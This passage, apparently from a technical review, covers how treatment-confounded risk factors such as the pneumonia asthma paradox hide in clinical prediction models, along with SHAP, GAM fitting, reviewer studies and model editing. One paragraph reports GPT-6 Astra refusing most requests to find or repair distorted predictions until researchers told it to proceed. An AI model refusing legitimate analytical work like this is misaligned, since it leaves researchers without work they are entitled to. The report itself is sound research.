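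With a baseline of −2.1, the model predicts a 36% chance of death for this patient, who has asthma, and 43% for an otherwise identical patient without it. A list of the factors that raise the first patient's predicted risk would omit asthma, because the model has learned that asthma lowers risk.

Ranking by absolute size, which ignores the sign, would put asthma fourth. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), a study of deaths in intensive care, defined each patient's top features as the three with the largest absolute SHAP values. A list of three would leave out asthma here too.

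Asthma could reach the top three for a younger patient with few other findings, but only if the display included factors that lower the predicted risk. That would be useful, since patients with few other risk factors are the ones a doctor following the model might send home.

### Viewing the whole model or one patient at a time

A graph of the whole asthma term shows the paradox regardless of which patients are in the hospital. A reviewer who checks individual patients can see it clearly only in those with asthma, because the +0.02 for everyone else is too small to attract attention. If 8% of patients have asthma, a random sample of 10 has a 57% chance of including at least one patient with asthma, and a 90% chance requires a sample of 28. For a condition that affects 1% of patients, a 90% chance requires a sample of 230.

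A reviewer can also use attributions to examine the whole model, by plotting every patient's SHAP value for a feature on one graph. For asthma in the simple additive model, the points would fall at −0.29 and +0.02. In a neural network they would usually be more scattered, because the effect of asthma could depend on age or other findings, but the graph would still show a general tendency towards lower risk. SHAP can therefore expose the paradox in a model that nobody can read directly, if the reviewer checks the direction of each effect across all patients.

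A common shortcut is to rank features by the average absolute size of their contributions. This removes the sign and pushes rare conditions down the list. For asthma in the example, the average is 2 × 0.31 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.046, whereas a condition with the same weight that affected half the patients would score 0.155. Caruana and colleagues recommend combining several measures of importance, including the largest contribution a term makes for any patient, which would be 0.29 for asthma. They also advise showing small models in full, with the terms in the order experts are used to.

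A plot of the whole model can show an unexpected sign that no one remarks on. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of death within five years to data on 25,535 people in a US health survey. Higher systolic blood pressure and a larger waist each lowered the predicted risk. Their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reports these directions but discusses only how the two versions of SHAP differ. Blood-pressure drugs could have contributed to the first result, as could serious illnesses that reduce both blood pressure and weight.

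### When correlated features share the effect

The pneumonia data contain several variables related to asthma, including wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of diseases. A model can spread the effect of the care asthmatics receive over all of them. If the weights were −0.10 on asthma, −0.12 on wheezing and −0.09 on chronic lung disease, no single term would look alarming, but a patient with all three would still get the full reduction of 0.31.

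Statisticians call this kind of overlap concurvity, meaning that curves for some features can approximate the curve for another. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes the extreme case of two identical features. If the pneumonia database had two identical asthma columns, a model could put −0.31 on one and 0 on the other, −0.155 on each, or −0.81 on one and +0.50 on the other, and its predictions would be the same. Centring the terms does not remove this ambiguity. The arbitrary split between the disease terms and the count of diseases, described earlier, is another example of the same problem.

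Partial overlap can be almost as troublesome. Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended directly on three variables, then replaced one of them with a variable that influenced the outcome only indirectly. The typical prediction error barely changed, rising from 0.528 to 0.539, but the second model's curves differed in which variables appeared to matter.

Software can help a reviewer look for related features. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for inspecting and editing GAMs that lists the features on which a selected group of patients is unusual. The researchers tried it on a GAM trained on the same pneumonia data, which had an AUC of 0.853. When they selected patients over 100 years old, whose predicted risk was surprisingly low, the tool showed that the group was disproportionately female. Selecting the asthmatics would presumably bring up wheezing, and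 the reviewer would then know to read the asthma and wheezing terms together.

Attributions can divide the effect a second time. Observational SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from patients who resemble the patient being explained on the known features, so a feature the model ignores can receive credit if it is correlated with one the model uses. Suppose the invented model gives asthma a weight of −0.31 and does not use wheezing, and that 70% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients wheeze. For an asthmatic who wheezes, observational SHAP gives −0.24 to asthma and −0.05 to wheezing. A wheezing patient without asthma also gets −0.05 for wheezing. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in the survey data, where body mass index received credit in a model that did not include it.

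Researchers disagree about which version is better. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) argues that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. One reason is that interventional SHAP may test the model on combinations of findings that no real patient has. Others object that the observational version can give credit to features the model does not use because they are correlated with features it does use.

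Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and observational SHAP values depends on the purpose, and they tested this in two settings. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's features to the average, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and they found more of the 40 with the observational ranking.

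A reviewer should use the interventional version to learn how asthma affects a model's predictions. The observational version is useful when asthma is not an input, since it could show that the model still predicts a lower risk for asthmatics based on wheezing or other findings. Neither version estimates how asthmatics would fare without the extra care.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

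The fitting method also affects what a reviewer sees in a GAM. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records. On the pneumonia data, the AUC was 0.853 for a GAM of boosted trees, 0.852 for a GAM of splines (smooth curves), and 0.853 for a method that favours flat curves.

Models this close in accuracy can assign different effects to important features. On records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, one GAM showed almost no effect of race on reoffending and another showed a strong effect. In the first model, each new tree used whichever feature reduced the error most. Strong features can then absorb the effects of weaker ones correlated with them, and Chang and colleagues warn that such a model can hide a bias it has learned. The standard method uses the features in turn, so weaker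 features keep more of their effect. On the pneumonia records, the model that always picked the best feature relied on fewer features and was only slightly less accurate (0.847).

A hospital that preferred the model with fewer features might find no asthma term and conclude that the model had no asthma problem, even though the model included the same effect through wheezing or another related variable. Chang and colleagues also found that such models tended to predict less well for small groups, and asthmatics were presumably a small group in the pneumonia records.

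Chang and colleagues tested which methods recover the right curves by replacing the real outcomes with simulated ones from five known models. They scored each method on how closely its curves matched the true ones, with 0 for the worst method and 100 for the best, and recorded its lowest score across the five. On the pneumonia data, splines scored 3.6, the standard boosted trees 40 and the method that favours flat curves 64. Their AUCs on the real outcomes had differed by only 0.001, so accuracy was a poor guide to whether the curves were right.

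Among the methods that Chang and colleagues compared, only GAMs made of trees showed the dips in risk at systolic pressures of 175, 200 and 225. But when they simulated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Trees can therefore produce irregularities at these pressures without any treatment threshold, which weakens the case that treatment caused the dips in the real data.

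Several types of model have learned a negative sign for asthma, so the sign is more certain than the size of the asthma term, the share of the effect assigned to related features, or the details of any curve.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) offers a way to measure part of this uncertainty by calculating the smallest and largest importance a feature has across many GAMs that all perform well. If the smallest value for asthma were zero, a model could perform well without an asthma term, so the lack of one would not be reassuring. Because the measure does not include the sign of a feature's effect, it could not show whether asthma looks protective in all of the models.

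### A model with 4,456 terms

An expert can read all 56 terms of the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each. Its AUC was 0.783, compared with 0.752 for logistic regression and 0.784 for boosted trees. But it had 4,456 terms, which would take more than 74 hours to read at one minute per term.

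The paper presents the model's predictions for three patients, with the six terms that raised each patient's risk most, but does not examine the full model. The three lists share no terms, so they cover 18 terms, or 0.4% of the model. Because all 18 raise risk, the lists could not have included a condition that the model had wrongly learned to treat as protective.

Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms do not fully explain a patient's risk. They expect fewer than 100 terms to matter for a typical patient, and their complete list orders the terms from those that raise risk most to those that lower it most. A reviewer could find a treatment-confounded risk factor by reading to the bottom of the list, but only for patients who had the condition.

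For one of the three patients, all six terms were drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. Together they added about 1.54 to the log odds of readmission, multiplying the odds by more than four. As in the earlier cases of confounding by indication, the drugs probably indicate how ill the patient was. Developers still face this problem. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* describes a neural network that uses blood transfusions, anaesthetics and drugs that raise blood pressure as inputs, and warns that these inputs may create a "treatment paradox".

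The readmission model's curves showed that a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in the past year lowered it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many of the patients with 100 to 200 visits come in once or twice a week for dialysis and get regular care while they are there. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed follow-up appointments, it might cut back the visits that were keeping these patients well.

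Newborns also had a low predicted risk of readmission, partly because the hospital would not have sent them home if they had been in danger. Discharging newborns sooner because of that low risk would repeat the mistake of the asthma rule.

### Attributions and the effects of treatment

No one seems to have published a test of whether feature attributions can pick out treatment-driven effects in a model of health records. The closest recent work uses simulated data or addresses a related question.

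*Causal SHAP* (2025) tested several attribution methods on a simple simulation of cardiovascular risk with known effects. The true value for a diet score was +0.55, but two standard methods got the sign wrong. SHAP with independent features gave −0.55, and Kernel SHAP gave −0.19. The paper's own method, which first estimates which variables influence which, gave +0.24, the right sign but less than half the true size.

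A causal method of this kind would not necessarily correct the asthma paradox. If the doctors were right, asthma's total effect under usual care was protective, so an accurate estimate would still be negative. The method would need information about treatment to show the danger of untreated asthma.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that an attribution can also be negative because of a collider, as in the birth-weight paradox. In its example, a carbohydrate-rich breakfast and the outcome the model predicts both affect another model input. The breakfast gets a negative attribution even though it does not protect anyone. Readers cannot tell from the attribution alone whether this happened or whether treatment made a dangerous condition look safe. The paper concludes that interpreting attributions requires causal knowledge from outside the model.

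Treatment records could help explain why asthma appears to lower the risk of death. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) notes that researchers have applied SHAP to models that predict who receives a treatment, to check whether the apparent reasons for treatment make clinical sense. A reviewer could compare such a model with the mortality model. If asthma lowered the predicted risk of death and raised the predicted chance of intensive care, the doctors' explanation that intensive care reduced these patients' risk would become more plausible.

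That would still not be proof, because patients who are more likely to get a treatment may also differ in other ways, as long-term dialysis patients do in the creatinine example. A reviewer could not make the comparison for the Pittsburgh asthmatics, because the data lack treatment variables.

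## How often reviewers notice a misleading risk factor

No published study appears to have measured how often reviewers notice a treatment-confounded risk factor. To do so, researchers would need to know which factors in a model are treatment-confounded, show the model to reviewers who don't know, and count how many they find. Clinicians have reviewed models built from real hospital records, but nobody knew how many errors the models contained. Other researchers have planted reversed risk factors in models and counted how many a language model found, but they created the reversals by altering the models' output, so treatment did not cause them.

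The asthma case gives no detection rate either. The Pittsburgh researchers noticed one suspicious rule, and Caruana later asked in his slides what other bad patterns the rule learner had missed. If the later model's terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain were both errors, the researchers caught one of at least three.

### Rating the risk before seeing the data

The closest match is a study in which clinicians judged the risk posed by various combinations of findings without seeing how many patients had died. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 24,508 intensive-care stays from the Boston database MIMIC-II. The model predicted death in hospital using 126 rules, each describing a group of patients by features such as age, heart rate and kidney function. Fifteen clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, rated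 each group on a five-point scale, from much less to much more at risk than the average patient, and took an average of 41 minutes to rate all 126.

The researchers then ranked the groups twice, by the clinicians' average rating and by actual mortality. The two rankings broadly agreed. The researchers examined the 12 groups where the rankings differed most, six that the clinicians' ratings had placed too high in risk and six that the ratings had placed too low.

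The clinicians ranked the risk too high for one group of patients, those with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Such a score normally means deep unconsciousness, but the database also gave the lowest possible score to patients with a breathing tube, because staff could not assess them. Of the 6,493 patients with a tube, 19% died, compared with 28% of the 1,236 patients who had a score below 8 and no tube.

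About 20% of these patients died overall, so a model with no information about breathing tubes would underestimate the risk of death for a patient with a truly low score by nearly 8 percentage points. This attenuation also involves a treatment, but the tube changed what staff recorded about the patient, whereas the doctors in the asthma case proposed that intensive care had changed whether the patient survived.

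Two other disagreements concerned the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they breathe. More than half of the patients had no recorded ratio, so the dataset listed the average, 332.6, for them. The clinicians expected patients with ratios above about 337 to be fairly safe. This was true of those without a breathing tube, of whom 4.6% died, but about 60% of the group had a tube, and 13% of those patients died. The clinicians' ratings may not be the only reason the researchers found the problem with missing ratios, because Caruana and a colleague had already told them about it.

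Gennatas and colleagues thought the clinicians had misjudged the risk for six of the remaining nine groups, overestimating the danger of old age and underestimating that of high blood urea nitrogen or bilirubin. The conclusion about age is open to doubt, because if doctors admit only the fitter 80-year-olds to intensive care, age will look less dangerous in the records than it is. The last three groups all included patients with very low coma scores, so breathing tubes may have affected them too.

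The clinicians only supplied ratings. The researchers found the errors by investigating the disagreements, writing to the database's maintainers, and using a later version of the data to work out which patients had been on a breathing tube. Three of the 12 disagreements led to a fault in the data, but nobody knows how many faults the ratings failed to reveal, and there was no comparison group.

This method would probably have flagged asthma in the pneumonia records, provided that the clinicians rated asthmatics as high-risk. Its main strength is that clinicians give their ratings before they see the data, so the model's output cannot sway them. It would be less good at finding attenuation, because a risk factor that looks weaker than it is may still rank roughly where it should.

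### Doctors reading risk curves

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes the asthma effect as "counter-intuitive to any physician", but this is an assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it. Terraneo and colleagues found similar mortality in pneumonia patients with and without asthma, so a lung specialist who knew that result might be only mildly surprised by a small negative term for asthma.

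*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested whether doctors could review a GA2M that predicted death in intensive care from MIMIC-III records. Twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany watched a ten-minute introductory video and then examined eight of the model's graphs, four for single features and four for pairs. The researchers had chosen the graphs so that half followed medical knowledge and half contradicted it. The model had learned these contradictions from the data.

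The doctors could read the graphs fairly well, answering 83% of yes-or-no questions about them correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. They typically felt certain they had understood the graphs. Their accuracy was about the same on the graphs that contradicted medical knowledge as on the others.

The reviewers agreed on which graphs belonged in the model about as much as expected by chance. Hegselmann and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and found a value of 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10).

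The paper does not report how often the doctors rejected the four graphs that contradicted medical knowledge, but the alpha of 0.01 limits how much more often they could have rejected these than the four sound graphs. If every doctor had kept the sound graphs and rejected the others, alpha would have been 1. With 12 doctors and eight graphs, an alpha of 0.01 means they kept the sound graphs at most about 30 percentage points more often than the others, and they may have kept both equally often.

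The doctors may still have noticed the contradictions. Hegselmann and colleagues think that some doctors kept most of the graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. The wording of the task may also have led doctors to keep misleading graphs. The doctors had only to say whether they would include each graph for predicting death in hospital, so a doctor could see that a graph was misleading as a guide to treatment and still have good reason to keep it.

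#### A team inspects a whole model

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a more realistic review at the same hospital. The model used data from 15,589 stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected all 85 terms together.

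Before the inspection, the team agreed on four kinds of problem: unfair differences in care, artefacts of how the hospital collected its data, contradictions of medical knowledge, and shapes nobody could interpret. The inspection took four hours, about three minutes per term. The team labelled 33 terms as problematic and removed 18.

Thirteen terms contradicted medical knowledge, but the team removed only six for that reason. They had decided to remove a term only when its problem was clear and affected a considerable number of patients. A rule like this tends to leave misleading terms for rare conditions in the model. If only 1% of patients had had asthma, a negative asthma term would probably have stayed.

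The paper does not say whether treatment caused any of the contradictions. One possible case is the curve for haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. Predicted risk was high between about 25% and 28.5% but lower just below that range, even though a lower haematocrit should be worse. Doctors give transfusions when haematocrit falls too far, which could produce this shape, but so could chance or differences between patients.

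The clearest success was with a blood-clotting test. The team saw from bar charts of the data that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, so what the model had learned from older results no longer applied. They removed five terms that used the test, but kept the curve for age, which had a peak at 60 that nobody could explain.

The team also noted that in their discussions they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they trusted the model more when a curve was hard to interpret. These habits are especially risky with treatment effects, because "these patients received better care" can explain almost any surprising drop in risk. The explanation of the chest-pain term in the pneumonia model may have arisen this way.

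Hegselmann and colleagues expected that other reviewers would have made different choices. No second team inspected the model, and nobody had a list of its true errors, so a detection rate cannot be calculated from the 18 removals. The team also saw only 80 of the 1,423 features in the hospital data, because an automatic procedure had removed the rest before the inspection. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure may have discarded confounders the team needed to spot a problem.

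The fitting method can hide an error as well. Chang and colleagues fitted several GAMs to MIMIC-II, the database with the missing oxygen ratios. The boosted-tree model and the one that favours flat curves both showed a sharp drop in risk at a ratio of 332, the value used for missing measurements. The spline model's curve could not bend sharply enough to show the drop. It was distorted between 300 and 600 instead, where it underestimated patients' risk. A reviewer who saw only the spline would have been unlikely to discover the cause.

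### Reversed risk factors planted in stroke models

Researchers can calculate a reviewer's detection rate by planting errors in models. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, as the reviewer. They trained eight models on patients from the International Stroke Trial, using 25 facts recorded when each patient joined. Half predicted death within six months, and the other half predicted death or dependency. They then made three faulty copies of each model: one with a reversed risk factor, one with a subgroup whose risk was too low, and one with an arbitrary jump in risk.

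The reversed risk factors are the nearest equivalent of the asthma term. If f(x) is a model's log odds for patient x, the faulty copy gives

f′(x) = f(x) − 2[f(x) − f(x₀)]

where x₀ is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value, such as alert instead of drowsy. If drowsiness added 0.8 to a patient's log odds in the original model, it subtracts 0.8 in the copy.

GPT-6 Astra had access only to the models' predictions, which it obtained by submitting invented patients. A typical run took 16 minutes. It reviewed each model three times and found the reversed factor in 21 of 24 runs. All three misses were on the same model, in which a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are) lowered the predicted risk of death. This was the smallest of the planted reversals, with an average effect of 0.29 in the original model. The others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

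The asthma effect in the pneumonia model is about −0.22, which is smaller than the reversal GPT-6 Astra missed. It was also too small to qualify for the test, which required an average effect of at least 0.25. One missed reversal does not establish a size below which errors go unnoticed, but the success rate of 21 in 24 applies to errors much larger than the asthma effect.

For comparison, Liu and Yang wrote a conventional program that found all eight reversals. It checked a list of ten factors known to worsen stroke outcomes and reported any that lowered the predicted risk on average. The language model had no list and relied on its own medical knowledge. A similar program would have caught the asthma rule if someone had put asthma on its list.

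GPT-6 Astra also raised many false alarms. It reported 156 effects as running in the wrong direction. Of these, 113 involved factors on the researchers' list, so a program could check them. The program confirmed only 22, one more than the 21 planted reversals GPT-6 Astra had found. Another 29 were true of some patients but not on average, and 62 did not appear in the model at all. The remaining 43 of the 156 involved factors with no established direction, so Liu and Yang could not score them.

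When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw of any kind, it almost always listed it first. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. In 11 of those runs, the first problem listed did not exist in the model. A hospital could not tell from such a list whether the first item was a serious error or not an error at all.

A common way to rule out false alarms is to check whether a pattern holds in new patients. Liu and Yang did this for 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra had reported in the unaltered models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors. This check is good for detecting noise, but like the test sets discussed earlier, it would miss a treatment-confounded risk factor.

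#### An error that came from the data

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted an error in the training data, where treatment-confounded risk factors also originate. They simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and lowered the recorded death rate among women farmers over 65, as if families had taken many of them home to die and nobody had recorded the deaths. A neural network trained on these records underestimated the group's log odds of death by 1.60. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra identified the group in all six runs.

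Finding this error required no medical knowledge, because the risk for older women farmers was inconsistent with the model's own effects of age, sex and occupation. A negative asthma term in an additive model conflicts only with what doctors know about asthma.

Under a one-sentence default instruction, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair distorted predictions. One of its arguments was that a prediction can't be called distorted without a reference for what it should be. The refusals stopped when the researchers told it to choose the most defensible reference and continue. Liu and Yang accept that its arguments were mathematically correct. The argument about references also applies to asthma, where the missing reference is the untreated risk.

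### GPT-4 and the pneumonia model

In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the risk curves of a GAM trained on the Pittsburgh pneumonia data. They wrote out each curve as a list of ranges and values, asked GPT-4 about one curve at a time, and then had it combine its notes.

In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-4 could read curves in this form, using 31 curves from six datasets. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 curves. GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the values correctly and found the largest jump in 9 curves.

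Bordt and colleagues give an example of the search for surprising effects but do not report a detection rate. When they prompted GPT-4 to find surprising patterns in the creatinine curve, its answer identified the fall in risk at very high levels. The answer gave two possible explanations, that there were too few patients at those levels for the model to learn from or that these patients received more aggressive care. A clinician judged the answer accurate and potentially useful. The prompt did not hint that treatment was involved, but it did direct GPT-4 to look for something odd in that particular curve.

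GPT-4 also wrote a general summary of the pneumonia model. It covered age, breathing rate, blood urea nitrogen, the number of diseases and several other measurements, but did not mention asthma, chest pain or chronic lung disease. The researchers had given GPT-4 a ranking of features by overall importance, in which common findings tend to rank above rare conditions. A doctor who relied on the summary would not have learned about the model's asthma effect.

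Human reviewers can miss errors in a language model's answers too. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old. GPT-4 converted the value of the age curve, 0.29, directly into a probability and answered 57.2%. The 2023 paper calls this correct, but 0.29 is only what age adds to the log odds. With baseline log odds of about −2.1, an otherwise average 82-year-old would have a risk of about 14%. The 57% answer should have looked suspicious, because 11% of patients in the database died.

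### With and without a warning

Most of these reviewers were looking for problems. The Münster team had agreed on a list of problems before their inspection. In the stroke study, the researchers prompted GPT-6 Astra to report effects that contradict medical knowledge and the two other kinds of flaw they had planted. To find surprising effects in the pneumonia model, researchers instructed GPT-4 to alert the user to abnormal patterns. People who use a prediction model in everyday work, or ask a language model to build one, usually have no such warning.

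*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested how much a warning matters when past treatment has affected the recorded outcomes, as in the asthma case. The study had 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic write prediction models instead of reviewing them. Each request described a dataset and its purpose and included ten example rows.

In the healthcare version, a health system wanted to find patients who needed extra support, using their future medical costs as a measure of need. Some patients in the records had already received the support, which may have changed their costs, so the code had to predict what costs would be without it. Zhang and Coston accepted three solutions: training only on patients who had not received support, including support as a variable and setting it to "no" for every prediction, or giving extra weight to unsupported patients who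 resembled the supported ones.

One of the other two versions involved investigations of suspected child abuse or neglect, and the other involved a job-training programme. The table shows the share of responses with acceptable code. The older group is six models tested in August 2026, and the newer group is five models available in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the request explained | Language models | Healthcare | Child welfare | Employment |
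|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the effect of past decisions | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| | Newer | 2% | 23% | 78% |
| How past decisions affect outcomes and how people will use the predictions | Older | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| | Newer | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| The exact target, assumption and method | Older | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a hint, only 3 of the newer models' 150 healthcare responses took into account the support that patients had received. When the request plainly described the situation, 99% did. The newer models could evidently solve the problem but rarely did unless the request drew attention to it.

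The healthcare result may overstate the practical harm. Only about 0.9% of patients in the records had received the support, so ignoring it would have changed most predictions very little. In the child-welfare version, where investigations were much more common, the newer models still failed in 77% of responses.

In 60 of the 150 healthcare responses, the newer models wrote that the support had affected the recorded costs, but their code did not account for it. Only 25 of those 60 responses included a warning that the predictions were not estimates of cost without support.

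A human analyst may not catch the mistake either. Zhang and Coston cite a study in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had randomly assigned preferences about how to do an analysis. The analysts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices, including which outcome to measure and which population to study.

The clinicians who worked with Gennatas and colleagues rated the danger of each group of patients. Comparing their ratings with actual mortality revealed the discrepancies, so the clinicians did not need a warning. A hospital could use the same approach when nobody suspects an error, although someone would still have to investigate each disagreement.

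### Testing with a famous example

The asthma paradox is a poor test of whether a language model can discover such errors. The pneumonia data have never been public, so GPT-4 cannot have memorised the patients' records. But as Bordt and colleagues acknowledge, published papers describe the dataset, and the asthma story is a standard example in research on interpretable models. A language model that flags asthma in a pneumonia model may be recalling the story, in which case its success is weak evidence of how it would do with a less famous condition.

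The employment results suggest how large this effect could be. Zhang and Coston suspect that the language models did best on that dataset because it is widely studied in causal research, which routinely allows for past treatment. Without a hint, the newer models wrote acceptable code in 78% of employment responses and 2% of healthcare responses. The researchers had renamed the variables and slightly altered the numbers to make the dataset harder to recognise. Other differences between the versions could also have contributed, such as the much larger share of people who had received job training (9.9%).

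Reversing a well-known result can test whether a language model is reading what it is given or repeating what it learned in training. Bordt and colleagues took a model of survival on the Titanic and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now increased the chance of survival, so it was not simply repeating facts about the disaster. It also called the result counterintuitive and suggested that confounding might be responsible.

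GPT-4 did less well with a model that identified a species of iris, which was based on another dataset GPT-4 had seen in training. After the researchers reversed the model, GPT-4 correctly reported that it associated the species with longer and wider petals, the opposite of the truth. In the part of its answer that the paper prints, GPT-4 recommended checking with an expert but did not point out the contradiction. It could describe a model correctly without comparing it with facts in its training data.

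A similar test for asthma would use two versions of the pneumonia model, one in which asthma lowers the predicted risk and one in which asthma raises it. A reviewer that was only repeating the asthma story from memory would probably flag asthma in both. The test would show whether the reviewer was reading the curve, but even a reviewer that read it could still correctly object to the first version because it remembered the story.

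Liu and Yang planted relationships on laboratory values with no medical meaning in their simulated networks, so that memory could not help identify them. This method cannot work for treatment-confounded risk factors, because a reviewer needs medical knowledge to recognise them. A fairer test would use a condition that doctors know is dangerous but that is not a famous example of the paradox. Researchers could simulate a treatment policy that hides the danger, train prediction models on the resulting records, and include effects as small as the one for asthma. They could then have clinicians and language models review the same prediction models, warning only half of each group that treatment might have distorted the risks.

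## Repairing the model or predicting risk under a chosen treatment

A developer who finds that a model underestimates the risk from asthma can edit it so that it no longer treats asthma as protective. An edit takes minutes and needs no new data, but it replaces the learned effect with someone's judgement. The developer can instead build a model that estimates each patient's risk with or without a specific treatment. This approach, called prediction under intervention, gives doctors the risk they need to know, but it requires records of who received the treatment and data on enough patients who went without it.

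### Editing the effect of asthma

In a logistic regression or an additive model, a developer can set the asthma term to zero or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term in the GA2M averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole, as Caruana and colleagues point out.

A neural network has no asthma term to change. Caruana and colleagues list three ways to retrain one: remove asthma from the inputs, leave asthmatics out of the training data, or record every asthmatic as having died. The last would stop the network from rating asthmatics as low risk, but Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that it confuses receiving care with dying.

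The table applies these repairs to the invented hospital, assuming that 10% of patients have asthma and that asthma is the model's only input. Asthmatics there have a 20% risk under standard care.

| Repair | Predicted risk for an asthmatic |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| Set the asthma term to zero | 11.1% |
| Drop asthma and retrain | 11.1% |
| Retrain without asthmatics | 11.4% |
| Change the weight from −0.31 to +0.61 | 19.1% |
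| Record every asthmatic as dead and retrain | About 100% |

Setting the asthma term to zero gives asthmatics the average patient's risk, which closes only 2.5 points of the 11.4-point gap between their predicted risk and their risk under standard care. If the hospital then gave 1,000 asthmatics standard care, the model would predict 111 deaths and 200 would occur. Redrawing the term brings the prediction close to the true risk, but only because the example is invented and the right weight is known, whereas in a real hospital someone would have to guess it.

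The repaired model would look worse on ordinary tests. Among 1,000 asthmatics in the test set, 86 die under usual care, so the repaired model's prediction of 111 deaths looks too high. The AUC falls from 0.51 to 0.50 because every patient now gets the same prediction.

### GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors and data scientists edit an additive model without writing code. It runs in a web browser and shows one risk curve at a time. The user selects part of the curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it, make it rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero.

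The program recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, for all patients or for a chosen group. It also keeps a history in which users can explain their changes and undo them, and it makes them confirm every edit before saving.

A physician and three researchers used GAM Changer to set the asthma effect to zero in a GAM trained on the Pittsburgh pneumonia data. The paper calls this edit conservative because asthmatics arguably should have a higher risk than average, and says further experiments are needed to decide whether to raise the effect above zero.

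The team also made two edits to the age curve. The predicted chance of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, which could have led a hospital to deny care to people just under 87. The team replaced the curve from 81 to 87 with a straight line. Above 100, the predicted risk fell to roughly that of a patient 30 years younger, so the team raised it to match the risk of slightly younger patients.

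Raising the predicted risk for patients over 100 lowered the model's accuracy by 0.0004 in a sample of 5,000 patients. The edit affected 28 patients, and the model wrongly classified two more survivors among them as likely to die. Judging by these figures, the edit did little damage to predictions of risk under usual care, but they don't measure whether it brought the model any closer to the risk without hospital treatment.

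#### Edits based on a doctor's priorities

The same paper describes edits to a model of sepsis treatment, trained on records of 26,564 children. Predicted risk dipped slightly at temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see how these children responded to fever-reducing drugs, so any sepsis treatment came too late to be counted in the model. They levelled the dip. The physician feared that a child might die because "he didn't trigger the model by falling into one of those dips".

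The edits reflect the physician's preference for false alarms over missed cases. The paper notes that false alarms do more harm in prostate cancer screening, so developers there might concentrate on lowering predicted risks. The sepsis model also predicted whether a child had received treatment. The edits therefore replaced some of the doctors' past decisions with one physician's view of who should be treated.

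Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model disagreed about when to edit. One thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. Another worried that people could add any relationship they liked. Five thought one odd-looking part of a curve made sense, but two of them flattened it anyway. The paper acknowledges that the program's safeguards cannot prevent harmful or malicious edits, and calls for guidelines on editing.

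#### Forcing a curve to rise

Forcing a risk curve to rise removes a suspicious peak but does not recover the risk without treatment. GAM Changer does this with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values with more patients.

In the earlier laboratory example with loose adherence to a treatment threshold, observed risk rose to 22.5% at levels 5 and 6 and fell to 15% at level 8. If each level in the table had the same number of patients, isotonic regression would assign a risk of about 20% to every level from 4 to 8, even though the untreated risk at level 8 is 40%. It would also lower the predictions at levels 5 and 6, which were already below the untreated risks of 25% and 30%.

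The new curve would look medically reasonable, and a reviewer would no longer have a peak to prompt further questions.

### How a dropped feature comes back

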